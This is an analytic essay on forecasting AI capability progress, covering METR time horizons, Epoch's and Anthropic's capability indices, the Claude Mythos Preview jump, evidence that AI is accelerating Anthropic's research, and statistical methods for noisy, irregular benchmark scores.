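METR's original suite combines different sets of tasks in a similar way. Of its 170 tasks, 66 are very short pieces of software work, and most of the rest are longer projects. A long project usually needs many steps to go right, so a small gain in reliability per step can greatly increase the chance of finishing it. Steady progress would therefore look faster once models had mastered the short tasks.

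The timing fits, because the short tasks make up 39% of the suite and the leading models' average score stayed near 40% from November 2023 until Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 48% in June 2024. This is only a rough check, since the average includes some successes on longer tasks, but it means the METR series can't be treated as fully independent confirmation of the ECI break.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another distortion in the scale. They estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks in METR's newer suite is for AI, using results from 26 AI systems. In their estimates, difficulty barely rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, whereas METR's method assumes that it rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30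 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The frontier crossed much of this flat stretch in 2024, when the horizon on the original suite rose from 6 minutes for Claude 3 Opus in February to 39 minutes for o1 in December. Part of that rise was therefore easier than it looks. But GPT-4 was already in the flat stretch in March 2023, and progress over the following year was slow. The distortion also can't explain the growth above 30 minutes, where the horizon doubled about every four months from o1 to GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth itself.

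The choice of tasks also affects the measured pace. For models released since 2023, METR (2026) estimates a doubling time of 131 days on its newer task suite, compared with 165 days on the old one.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, which is consistent with several of these explanations. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. WeirdML is also a single benchmark, so a change in the mix of tests can't affect its trend. It may also have too little data to reveal a break, since it has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, and Epoch's first window for it ended in January 2025, after o1 came out.

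The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers have deliberately worked to improve performance and computers can easily check answers. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose quality is harder to check. The evidence for a break is therefore stronger for these measured skills than for AI capability as a whole. A forecaster can apply the faster trend fairly directly to automated programming, but would need separate evidence for legal advice or management.

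### A sigmoid fitted to the same horizons

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the fast progress might soon end. They fitted a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that first accelerates and then levels off, to METR's 15 record-setting models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. With $h$ for the horizon in minutes and $d$ for the release date,

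$$h = \frac{\gamma}{1+e^{-(\delta_1 d+\delta_2)}}$$

The curve is steepest at its inflection point, where it reaches half its ceiling $\gamma$. Ge and colleagues date this point to 6 June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

This comparison favours the sigmoid. Ge and colleagues chose its three constants to minimise errors in minutes, while METR fits two constants to the logarithm of the horizon. Errors in minutes depend mostly on the latest models. An error of 5 minutes is small for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon is 162 minutes, but about as large as GPT-4's whole horizon. Ge and colleagues also measured the errors of both curves on the data used to fit them. They acknowledge these problems and say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are rather than make a rigorous forecast.

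They proposed a second model, in which capability is the product of two sigmoids, one for base models and one for reasoning. As growth from one technology slows, growth from the next picks up, so the product can look exponential for years. They estimated that base models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would reach its own in June 2026. This model stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026, so the horizons from early 2026 couldn't test its predicted plateau.

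The simple sigmoid was easier to check. Ge and colleagues don't report its ceiling, but METR's scores around June 2025 put the inflection at about 100 minutes, which implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in their data, has a horizon of 289 minutes on the same suite, though the interval for that estimate, 109 to 1,225 minutes, includes the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same week as the paper, reached about 12 hours on METR's newer suite, more than three times the ceiling. The change of suite can't explain much of this, since Opus 4.5 has almost the same horizon on both. An exponential with METR's original seven-month doubling time would also have been far too low.

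Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* cites the paper by Ge and colleagues as the leading example of forecasters expecting a trend to flatten just as they analyse it. The version presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, still places the inflection point in the past. Progress may still level off, but the plateau fitted to the 2025 data did not appear.

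Astral Codex Ten suggests that a forecaster who doesn't understand what drives a trend should assume it has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. Under this rule, a trend that has lasted $t$ years has a chance of $x/(t+x)$ of ending within the next $x$ years. If the AI trend began in 2019, it has lasted seven years and has a 22% chance of ending within the next two. If a new trend began with the reasoning models of September 2024, it is only about two years old and has a 50% chance of ending in that time.

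## What can one unusually strong model show, and what did later models add?

The trend that began with reasoning models was about nineteen months old when a single model seemed to break it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. In the model's system card, the document that reports a developer's tests of a model, Anthropic plotted it on the AECI, its own version of the ECI. The AECI includes internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. Earlier Claude models had stayed close to a straight line. On Anthropic's graph, Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, is at about 153 and Mythos Preview is at about 161. At the old pace, that 8-point gain would have taken about six months.

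### How one score produced two slopes

Anthropic fitted a line to its scores and let the slope change once, at the release of a chosen model. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, in November 2025, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a slope ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

Almost nothing differs between the two fits except the date. Suppose the new model lies $g$ points above the old line, the old slope is $b$ points a year, and the breakpoint comes $\tau$ years before the new model. A line that leaves the old one at the breakpoint and passes through the new score has to make up the whole gap in that time, so

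$$\text{slope ratio} = 1 + \frac{g}{b\,\tau}$$

Mythos Preview lay about 5.8 points above the old line. With an old slope of 15.6 points a year, the formula gives these ratios:

| Breakpoint | Time before Mythos Preview | Ratio from a 5.8-point gap | Anthropic's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year earlier | 365 days | 1.4 | |
| Opus 4.5 | 134 days | 2.0 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 61 days | 3.2 | 4.28 |
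| One month earlier | 30 days | 5.5 | |

The formula doesn't reproduce Anthropic's ratios exactly, so Anthropic's fits must rest on a different gap or different dates. But the pattern is the same, and the ratio grows without limit as the breakpoint approaches the new model. The 4.28 ratio therefore mostly reflects the two months between two releases.

The score is also uncertain. If its standard error is 2 points, roughly that of Epoch's scores, the ratio has a standard error of 0.8 with the later breakpoint and 0.35 with the earlier one. That is too little to explain the surprise, but it doesn't account for the possibility of a one-time jump. With the later breakpoint, the formula for blending the old and new slopes would put 88% of the weight on the new slope, because it treats noise as the only possible source of error in that slope. If the 5.8 points were a level shift, the forecaster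 should not have changed the slope at all.

### Four explanations in April

Measurement noise, the simplest explanation, is unlikely to have caused the 5.8-point gap unless the AECI is much noisier than the ECI, because the gap is nearly three times a 2-point standard error. It is more plausible that the AECI favours Anthropic's models, since Anthropic may optimise them more heavily for the internal benchmarks that only the AECI contains.

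Others suspected a larger training run. Leaked information described a new tier of Claude models, larger than Opus. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, guessed that Anthropic had used about $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations and that bigger or better pretraining (the initial text-prediction stage) explained much of the gain. That much computing roughly matched Epoch AI's long-run trend for the largest models, though it may have been above Anthropic's own trend.

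Anthropic may also have been catching up. In Epoch's quarterly series, no Claude model ranked first at the end of any quarter from September 2024 to March 2026. A company behind the frontier can improve faster than the frontier does, partly because its rivals have already shown what is possible.

The explanation with the largest consequences was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic rejected this explanation for this model. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and said it had confirmed in interviews that the researchers had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. It didn't publish the details. It also said it didn't know whether the steeper trend would continue.

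| Explanation | Next models of the same size | Next smaller models | Later pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance or a flattering test | Back near the old line | Near the old line | Unchanged |
| Larger training run | About 6 points above the old line, and parallel to it | Near the old line | Unchanged |
| Catching up | Climb quickly until Anthropic leads | Climb too | Falls to the pace of other developers |
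| AI speeding up research | Further and further above the old line | The same, after a delay | Stays high or keeps rising |

### Opus 4.7 returns to the line

The next score came nine days later. Claude Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the old line, well within measurement error. Fitting the new slope to both models, with the old line kept fixed, removes almost half of the apparent acceleration. The ratio of the new slope to the old falls from 3.2 to 2.1 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, and from 2.0 to 1.6 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5.

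Opus 4.7 scored roughly 4 points less than Mythos Preview, so it set no record. A frontier series, which tracks only records, would have shown the jump but not the return to the trend line. That return is visible only because Anthropic plots its other models too.

The result counts against a general improvement that had already reached every Claude model, but it is much weaker evidence about the other explanations. Opus 4.7 probably belonged to a smaller tier, in which case a larger training run for Mythos Preview would not have improved it. It also came too early to test whether Mythos Preview could speed up research, since Anthropic must have done most of the work on Opus 4.7 before its researchers had the stronger model. A forecaster in late April could reasonably have called Mythos Preview an outlier or a level shift. Testing the feedback explanation would require models that Anthropic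 began developing after its researchers had Mythos Preview.

### METR looks inside Anthropic

Those models existed by the summer. Most outsiders could not see them, but METR could. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and on 5 November it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The staff had benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, counts of merged code, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people and that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

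METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgment is that Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It makes sense that this range is wider than the interval around 1.9, which covers only the statistical error of one fit to one index. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

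If Anthropic had continued at its old rate of 15.5 points a year apart from the 5.8-point jump in April, it would have gained 21.3 points in the year, or 1.4 times the old rate. That is just below METR's interval and well below its central estimate of 1.9, which requires about 14 points beyond the old rate. So something more must have happened after April, unless the analysis choices that give the lowest ratios are right.

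This also allows a rough check of the forecasts available in April. The next table shows how far above the old trend line each forecast would have put Anthropic's best model by mid-October 2026.

| Reading of Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Points above the old line by October |
|---|---|
| Outlier | 0 |
| Level shift | 5.8 |
| Slope change at Opus 4.5 | 12 |
| Slope change at Opus 4.6 | 36 |
| *METR's later estimate, converted to points* | *14 (8 to 28)* |

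The slope change with the earlier breakpoint comes closest. That was partly luck, because the steep slope came from fitting a line through a jump, and the progress that justified it came later. Adding Opus 4.7 to the fit would have been good practice, but it would have lowered the forecast and made it less accurate. The fit at Opus 4.6 overshot so badly because it assumed that the rate from two months of data would continue indefinitely.

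### The part played by unreleased models

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent models that METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 2's training run ended in July, Model 3's between August and September, and Model 4's between September and October. Their scores are the first from models that Anthropic finished well after Mythos Preview became available to its researchers.

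Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, had reported an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes new unreleased models. The blog thezvi argues that the public models alone were still consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and the same pace of progress before and after it, but that the internal models rule this out.

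"Rule out" is too strong for three models from one company, two of which finished training within about two months of each other. If they share a new training method, they are closer to one surprise than to three, like o1-mini and o1 in 2024. Still, their results match what a change in slope predicts, not what a simple return to the old trend line predicts. The gap between what a company has and what it shows publicly matters for every method here, and it also changes when a break appears to outsiders.

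### Why other developers lower the ratio

The ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of its recent growth only a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. In that case, the rivals' scores are a poor guide to real progress, and including them could hide some of the acceleration.

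The first reading is close to the catching-up explanation. METR lists unusually low growth at Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 as one reason its estimate may be too high, since a slow start raises the ratio just as a fast finish does. If Anthropic's true old rate were 18 points a year instead of 15.5, the same recent growth of about 29.5 would give a ratio of 1.6.

Epoch's public data fit the lower figure better. Through August 2026, the best scores of reasoning models from all developers still followed a line of 14 points a year. Anthropic could have doubled its pace without changing that trend, because other companies set the records for most of the period. The 1.9 describes one developer's internal models on that developer's index, so a forecaster who applies it to the whole frontier is assuming that the other developers are speeding up too.

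### Was it AI?

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. This makes a larger training run a less likely explanation for the year as a whole. It could still explain what happened in April, because one model can have an unusually large run while a company's compute grows at its normal rate.

METR attributes a majority of the present acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, and Infobae reports METR's rough estimate as 80%. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times the old rate without it. METR calls the share very uncertain. It also thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the break began, which is compatible with Anthropic's claim that people, not models, made the advances behind Mythos Preview.

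The public has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including evidence behind the attribution to AI. METR could say that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but said exactly how much is hard to say, and promised a report with the company's own analysis.

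METR's staff disagreed, and those who saw the redacted material say that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A forecaster might therefore treat the 1.9 as a measurement and the 80% as the judgment of well-informed people. That judgment deserves some weight, because METR has no obvious reason to exaggerate and thought in advance that a marked acceleration would be surprising, but nobody outside METR can rerun the analysis.

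A small difference in the ratio can decide whether a company's policy threshold is met. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a report in August, Anthropic publicly put the effect of AI below a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR used figures from the private version of that report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator. In the companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

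### From faster researchers to faster progress

The case for a feedback loop depends on how much faster researchers work with AI and how much that speedup improves the models. In an informal Slack poll with 130 responses, Anthropic staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive as they would be without AI. By October, users of the best internal model put the figure at about 12 times. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, since people gave them quickly and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

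Another source offers some support. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, used this figure in several standard economic models, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. All the models gave a researcher uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

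Even a true uplift of 12 would not make progress 12 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas, and AI doesn't supply that. A simple way to express the loss is a power law, with $u$ for the uplift and $\rho$ for the share of it (in logarithms) that reaches overall progress:

$$\text{progress multiplier} = u^{\rho}$$

Anthropic wrote in April that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what it had observed. Greenblatt thought an uplift of 4 would already speed up progress by a factor of about 1.75.

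Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubled pace. Progress comes from more training compute and from better software, and compute hasn't sped up. If software supplied half of past progress, it now has to improve 3 times as fast to double the total, and if it supplied two thirds, 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for other causes. The next step assumes that researchers and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that software progress grows with the square root of researchers' work. A software speed-up of 2 to 3 then takes an uplift of 4 to 9. Cotra adds something because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and arrives at about 10. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.)

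Treating each of these views as a value of $\rho$ shows how differently they read the same polls:

| View | $\rho$ | Progress with an uplift of 4 | Progress with an uplift of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in April (40 needed to double) | 0.19 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Cotra (about 10 needed to double) | 0.30 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Greenblatt (4 gives 1.75) | 0.40 | 1.75 | 2.7 |

The October poll fits a doubled pace well if Cotra's figures are right. But all three multipliers for an uplift of 12 lie within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so we can't use the measured acceleration to determine which $\rho$ is correct. The polls can't confirm the measurement either. If staff overstate their uplift by a factor of two and the true figure is 6, Cotra's $\rho$ gives a multiplier of 1.7 instead of 2.1.

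### Why a one-time jump and a feedback loop both fit

A year of faster growth can come from several one-time gains. Anthropic might have moved its whole range to larger models, adopted a better training method and cleaned up its data, with each gain carrying over to every later model. Fourteen points of such gains, spread over a year, would produce a slope ratio of 1.9. Once the gains ended, growth would return to the old rate, starting from a higher level.

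In a feedback loop, better models would help researchers produce the next ones sooner, so the pace would rise a little with each round. With only a year of noisy scores at irregular dates so far, a rising pace is hard to distinguish from a constant fast one.

AI assistance can also produce either pattern, depending on whether the uplift keeps growing. The reason is Cotra's point about easy ideas, that each software improvement takes more work to find than the last. Before AI helped much, Anthropic's growing staff and computing power offset this and kept the pace roughly steady. Suppose AI now makes every researcher ten times as fast and then improves no further. Progress speeds up at first, but researchers also reach the harder problems sooner. The pace gradually falls back to what the growth in staff and compute can support, so the lasting result is a level shift.

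As problems get harder, the uplift has to keep growing to hold the faster pace, and it has to grow faster than the problems get harder for the pace to rise. So even if AI caused most of the acceleration, that doesn't mean the acceleration will feed on itself. The polls do suggest that the uplift is growing, from 4 in April to 12 in October. With Cotra's $\rho$ of 0.30 and no allowance for harder problems, that growth would multiply the pace by 1.4 in six months, or nearly double it in a year if it continued.

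### What each would mean for 2027

The next table extends Anthropic's AECI from October 2026 at the old pace of 15.5 points a year, at the new pace of 1.9 times that, and at a pace that starts at the new rate and doubles steadily every year. The doubling in the last row is an illustration, not METR's forecast.

| Points gained since October 2026 by | April 2027 | October 2027 | October 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
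| One-time gains end, old pace returns | 8 | 16 | 31 |
| New pace holds | 15 | 29 | 59 |
| Pace doubles every year | 18 | 42 | 127 |

If the one-time gains are over, Anthropic reaches a level in October 2027 that it would otherwise reach in April. That six-month delay matters to a government preparing for more capable systems but leaves most plans intact. By 2028 the rows are far enough apart to describe very different situations. The last row also takes the index far outside the range in which anyone has checked what a point means.

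Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) within a year. METR is more cautious. It saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in its view of those limits, which changed several times during the assessment. Progress has also been fast for only a year, so the lack of an observed bottleneck is weaker evidence that none will appear. For instance, a shortage of computing power for experiments may start to slow progress only when researchers have far more ideas than they can test.

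Some forecasters have already shortened their timelines in response to METR's figures. The table suggests what they should watch for.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Forecasters can use the next strong Claude models to distinguish a jump that has ended from a lasting change in slope fairly soon. After six months, the first two rows differ by 7 points, more than three times the likely error of a single score. The second and third rows differ by only 3 points in April 2027, too little for one model's score to distinguish them, but by 13 points in October. Forecasters can therefore hope to know within half a year whether the new pace has lasted, but they need about a year to see whether it is rising.

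Cheaper models offer a second test. If the gains of 2026 came from size, smaller models should trail the large ones by a fixed or growing amount, but if research has sped up, they should also rise above the old trend line. In July Epoch gave Claude Opus 5 an ECI of 159 and the more expensive Claude Fable 5 a score of 161, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. The 2-point gap equals about seven weeks of ordinary progress, which makes a large gain limited to the biggest models unlikely. However, this comparison covers only one pair of models, and the gap is no larger than the error in either score.

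If Anthropic was only catching up, its progress should slow to the common pace once it leads. If its models are speeding up its research in a feedback loop, that slowdown shouldn't happen, and rivals who use equally good models for research should speed up too.

The most direct evidence would come from comparing growth in software efficiency, measured separately from compute, with the uplift researchers get from AI. AI would be a poor explanation for fast progress if that uplift levelled off while progress stayed fast. If efficiency gains kept growing in step with the uplift, the feedback loop would be hard to deny. Anthropic has these data, and its promised report could publish some of them.

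Testing models on work that a computer can't easily check would show how far these results extend. METR says its estimate may overstate the acceleration because the AECI focuses on checkable tasks, or understate it because the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### Claude Fable 5.2 on the public scale

The first public test came in November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI gives it an ECI of 174. Epoch's trend line, fitted to data up to 1 September, was at about 168 that month, so the score is about 6 points above the forecast and near the upper edge of the 90% prediction interval. This surprise is easier to interpret than the one in April because Epoch scores all developers' models on one scale and fixed the line before the release, although a later recalibration could still change the size of the surprise by a point or so.

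The score makes catching up a less convincing explanation, because the surprise is measured relative to the frontier of all developers, and a company in the lead has no one to catch up to. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on many benchmarks.

One unusually strong model can't show whether capability jumped once or began to improve faster. Claude Fable 5 was almost exactly on Epoch's trend line in June. If the pace had doubled that month, the frontier would have been 5.8 points above the line five months later. A one-time gain of 6 points at any time in those five months would have put it in almost the same place. The same problem arose in April with a different model and a worse scale.

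If Fable 5.2 was an outlier, the best model in May 2027 should score about 175, in line with Epoch's old trend. If the trend moved up but kept the same slope, the best model should score about 181. If the slope doubled, it should score about 188.

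## What do few, irregular and revised measurements do to these methods?

Forecasters developed smoothing, tracking signals and break tests largely for series such as monthly sales, where values arrive on schedule, are about equally accurate, and keep the same unit of measurement. AI scores arrive irregularly, their margins of error vary widely, and researchers keep revising the tests that produce them. Each of these differences can create a false break or hide a real one.

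### When releases come in clusters

Epoch AI's September 2026 data contain one model released in January 2026 and nine released in February. If a forecaster smooths all the scores with an $\alpha$ of 0.2 per release, the forecast from the start of each month keeps 80% of its weight over January but only 13% over February. It loses more weight in February because developers released more models, not because it went out of date faster.

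The remedy is to make $\alpha$ depend on the time since the previous score. With the gap measured in the period for which the forecaster chose $\alpha$,

$$\alpha(\text{gap}) = 1-(1-\alpha)^{\text{gap}}$$

With an $\alpha$ of 0.2 per quarter, the old forecast keeps about 93% of its weight each month, no matter how many models come out.

For example, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 raised the ECI record by 2.4 points 16 days later, a pace of 55 points a year. Suppose a forecaster who smooths the pace of progress had expected 14 points a year. Treating the 16 days as a full quarter raises the forecast to 22. But 16 days is only 0.18 of a quarter, so the formula reduces $\alpha$ to 0.038, and the forecast rises to 15.6. The constant $\beta$ in Trigg's tracking signal needs the same adjustment.

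When two models come out on the same day, as o1-mini and o1-preview did, the time gap in the formula is zero, so the second score has no effect. A forecaster should average such scores or keep the higher one before applying the formula.

Scores can also arrive out of order. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, added Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, 25 days after its release. It added Gemini 3 Pro, a slightly older model, only in February 2026, 77 days after release. METR says that an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks and that it may skip some models. A forecaster who updates a smoothed value as each result appears would treat Gemini 3 Pro as the newer model. To avoid this, the forecaster has to go back to the last forecast before Gemini 3 Pro's release and redo the later updates in order of release.

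### How much a noisy score should count

A fixed $\alpha$ also gives a well-measured score the same influence as a poorly measured one. The Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects from noisy readings, replaces $\alpha$ with a *gain*:

$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}$$

When a new score arrives, the forecaster adds $K$ times the forecast error to the estimate. $K$ depends on $P$, the variance of the forecast before the score arrives, and $R$, the variance of the measurement error. $K$ is close to 1 when the forecast is much less precise than the measurement ($P$ is much larger than $R$), and close to 0 when the reverse is true.

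Epoch's published intervals give a rough value for $R$, since a 90% interval for a normal error is 3.29 standard errors wide. The next table uses an assumed standard deviation of 2 points for the forecaster's prediction for each model, so $P$ is 4.

| Model | 90% interval | Standard error | Gain | Revision after a 3-point surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 148.6 to 150.8 | 0.7 | 0.89 | 2.7 |
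| o1-mini | 133.0 to 138.0 | 1.5 | 0.63 | 1.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 2.0 | 0.51 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4 | 120.8 to 130.1 | 2.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 140.5 to 157.8 | 5.2 | 0.13 | 0.4 |

The same surprise should therefore move the forecast about seven times as far for GPT-5.1 as for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The last row is only approximate because the filter assumes symmetrical errors, while Qwen3-Max's interval reaches 14 points above its score of 143.8 but only 3 below.

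After each update, $P$ shrinks to $(1-K)P$. It then grows until the next score, because the true level may have moved. A longer gap means a larger $P$ and a larger gain, so the filter also handles irregular spacing. If the gaps and the precision never varied, the gain would settle at a constant, and the filter for a series without a trend would become simple exponential smoothing. Few people who choose an $\alpha$ of 0.2 have checked that the variance of the true changes from one period to the next is one twentieth of the measurement variance, as it must be for 0.2 to be the right constant.

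A forecaster who suspects a break should increase $P$, because the old forecast has become less reliable. Raising the forecast's standard deviation from 2 points to 4 increases the gain for a score as noisy as Claude Fable 5's from 0.51 to 0.81. The filter doesn't increase $P$ in response to a suspected break unless the forecaster adds a rule for it.

Treating every model's error as independent may also make the gain too small. If the errors in Epoch's 13 record scores since September 2024 were independent, the scores should scatter around their trend line by about 1.5 points. They scatter by only 1.2, which is weak evidence that the models share part of their error. Epoch fixes its scale at 130 and 150, so every score above 150 depends on its estimate of how difficult the newer benchmarks are. An error in that estimate makes all the recent scores too high or too low together. It largely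 cancels when we compare two recent models, but it can distort the slope of the whole trend.

### Related models and a series of records

OpenAI released 10 of those 13 record-setting models. Models from one developer share training methods and data, so an error in forecasting one tends to recur in the next. If each forecast error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it, 13 scores estimate the average error about as precisely as five independent scores would. The running sum of the errors also varies more than it would if they were independent. If a forecaster assumes independence and sets a limit at three standard deviations, the sum will be outside that limit after 13 scores about one time in 15, instead of one in 370.

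In the ECI data, neighbouring errors around Epoch's line have a correlation of only about 0.02. This is somewhat reassuring, but 13 scores are too few to rule out a true correlation of 0.4. The danger of correlated errors is probably greatest just after a new method appears, as with o1-mini and o1.

A forecaster who keeps only record scores can fill in a value for every day, because a record stands until another model beats it. Between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5, this turns 13 scores into 636 daily values. A formula that treats those values as independent would give a standard error about seven times too small, because most of them repeat the previous day's score.

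Record scores are also more likely to be lucky measurements. In summer 2026, four models from OpenAI and Anthropic had ECI scores between 161.1 and 162.5, each with a standard error of nearly 2 points. If the four were equally capable and their errors independent, the best score would on average be almost 2 points too high, and with eight such models it would be about 2.6 points too high. So the frontier can appear to speed up just because developers release more models of similar strength. The shared errors make this bias smaller, but the intervals don't show by how much.

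A tracking signal will also detect a leap sooner than a stop. Quarterly gains in a frontier series can't fall below zero, so a forecast gain of 3.5 points can be too high by at most 3.5 points but too low by any amount. With the settings used earlier for Page's rule, a gain above 9.1 points raises an alarm in one quarter, while a complete stop takes two quarters to raise one.

A trend line fitted to record-setting models doesn't reflect a stop in progress until another model sets a record. On 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had led Epoch's data for 84 days, and the trend line had risen 2.7 points above its score. This shortfall did not affect Epoch's fit because no model had set a record since June. Claude Fable 5.2 more than made up the gap in November, but a forecaster in September could not have known that. Tracking the best score at regular dates is also useful, as long as forecasters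 don't count repeated values as new evidence.

### When the test itself changes

In January 2026 METR moved from its original task suite to Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but people had completed only 5 of those 31 under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

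The new suite changed the horizons of old models by very different amounts. GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. This makes it risky to combine old and new values. The next table shows the doubling time between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, released 109 days apart, under different combinations of the two suites.

| Values used | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Implied doubling time |
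|---|---|---|---|
| Original suite for both | 138 minutes | 289 minutes | 102 days |
| New suite for both | 214 minutes | 320 minutes | 188 days |
| Original for GPT-5, new for Opus 4.5 | 138 minutes | 320 minutes | 90 days |

Two models are too few to estimate a trend, but forecasters often have to use the last two or three values to judge whether a trend has broken.

The new suite also shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecaster's commentary on the update, treats the faster estimates of progress as the most important news. METR is more cautious and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. Most of the difference between 89 days and METR's well-known figure of seven months, or 196 days, comes from the choice of starting date. On the original suite, starting in 2024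 instead of 2019 reduces the doubling time to 109 days, and the new tasks account for only the last 20 days.

METR revised its estimates a second time on 3 March. It fits an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate at different task lengths, and the 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR (2026) found that a penalty term in the fit had made all the curves slightly too flat. For a model that passes most of the suite, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

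Revising a measurement down by 20% removes 0.32 of a doubling, or about a month of progress if the doubling time is 89 days. If only the latest value is revised, the estimated doubling time rises from 89 days to 93 when the trend is fitted to two years of data, but to 106 when it is fitted to six months. A revision that hardly affects the long-run trend can therefore change whether progress appears to have sped up recently.

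Some equally reasonable choices would change the results more. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours on the full suite, but just over 7 hours without the public tasks. If METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon would fall to 9 hours, even though its performance would have improved. Fewer failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

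Noise in the estimated task lengths adds uncertainty. METR thinks correcting for it might reduce the leading models' horizons by around 30%, but can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The published confidence intervals leave this noise out and are still often a factor of two wide in each direction, or about three months of progress either way. In a separate METR (2026) note on the measure's limitations, one of its main authors warns that many people overstate the precision of time horizons.

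### How a ceiling distorts the trend

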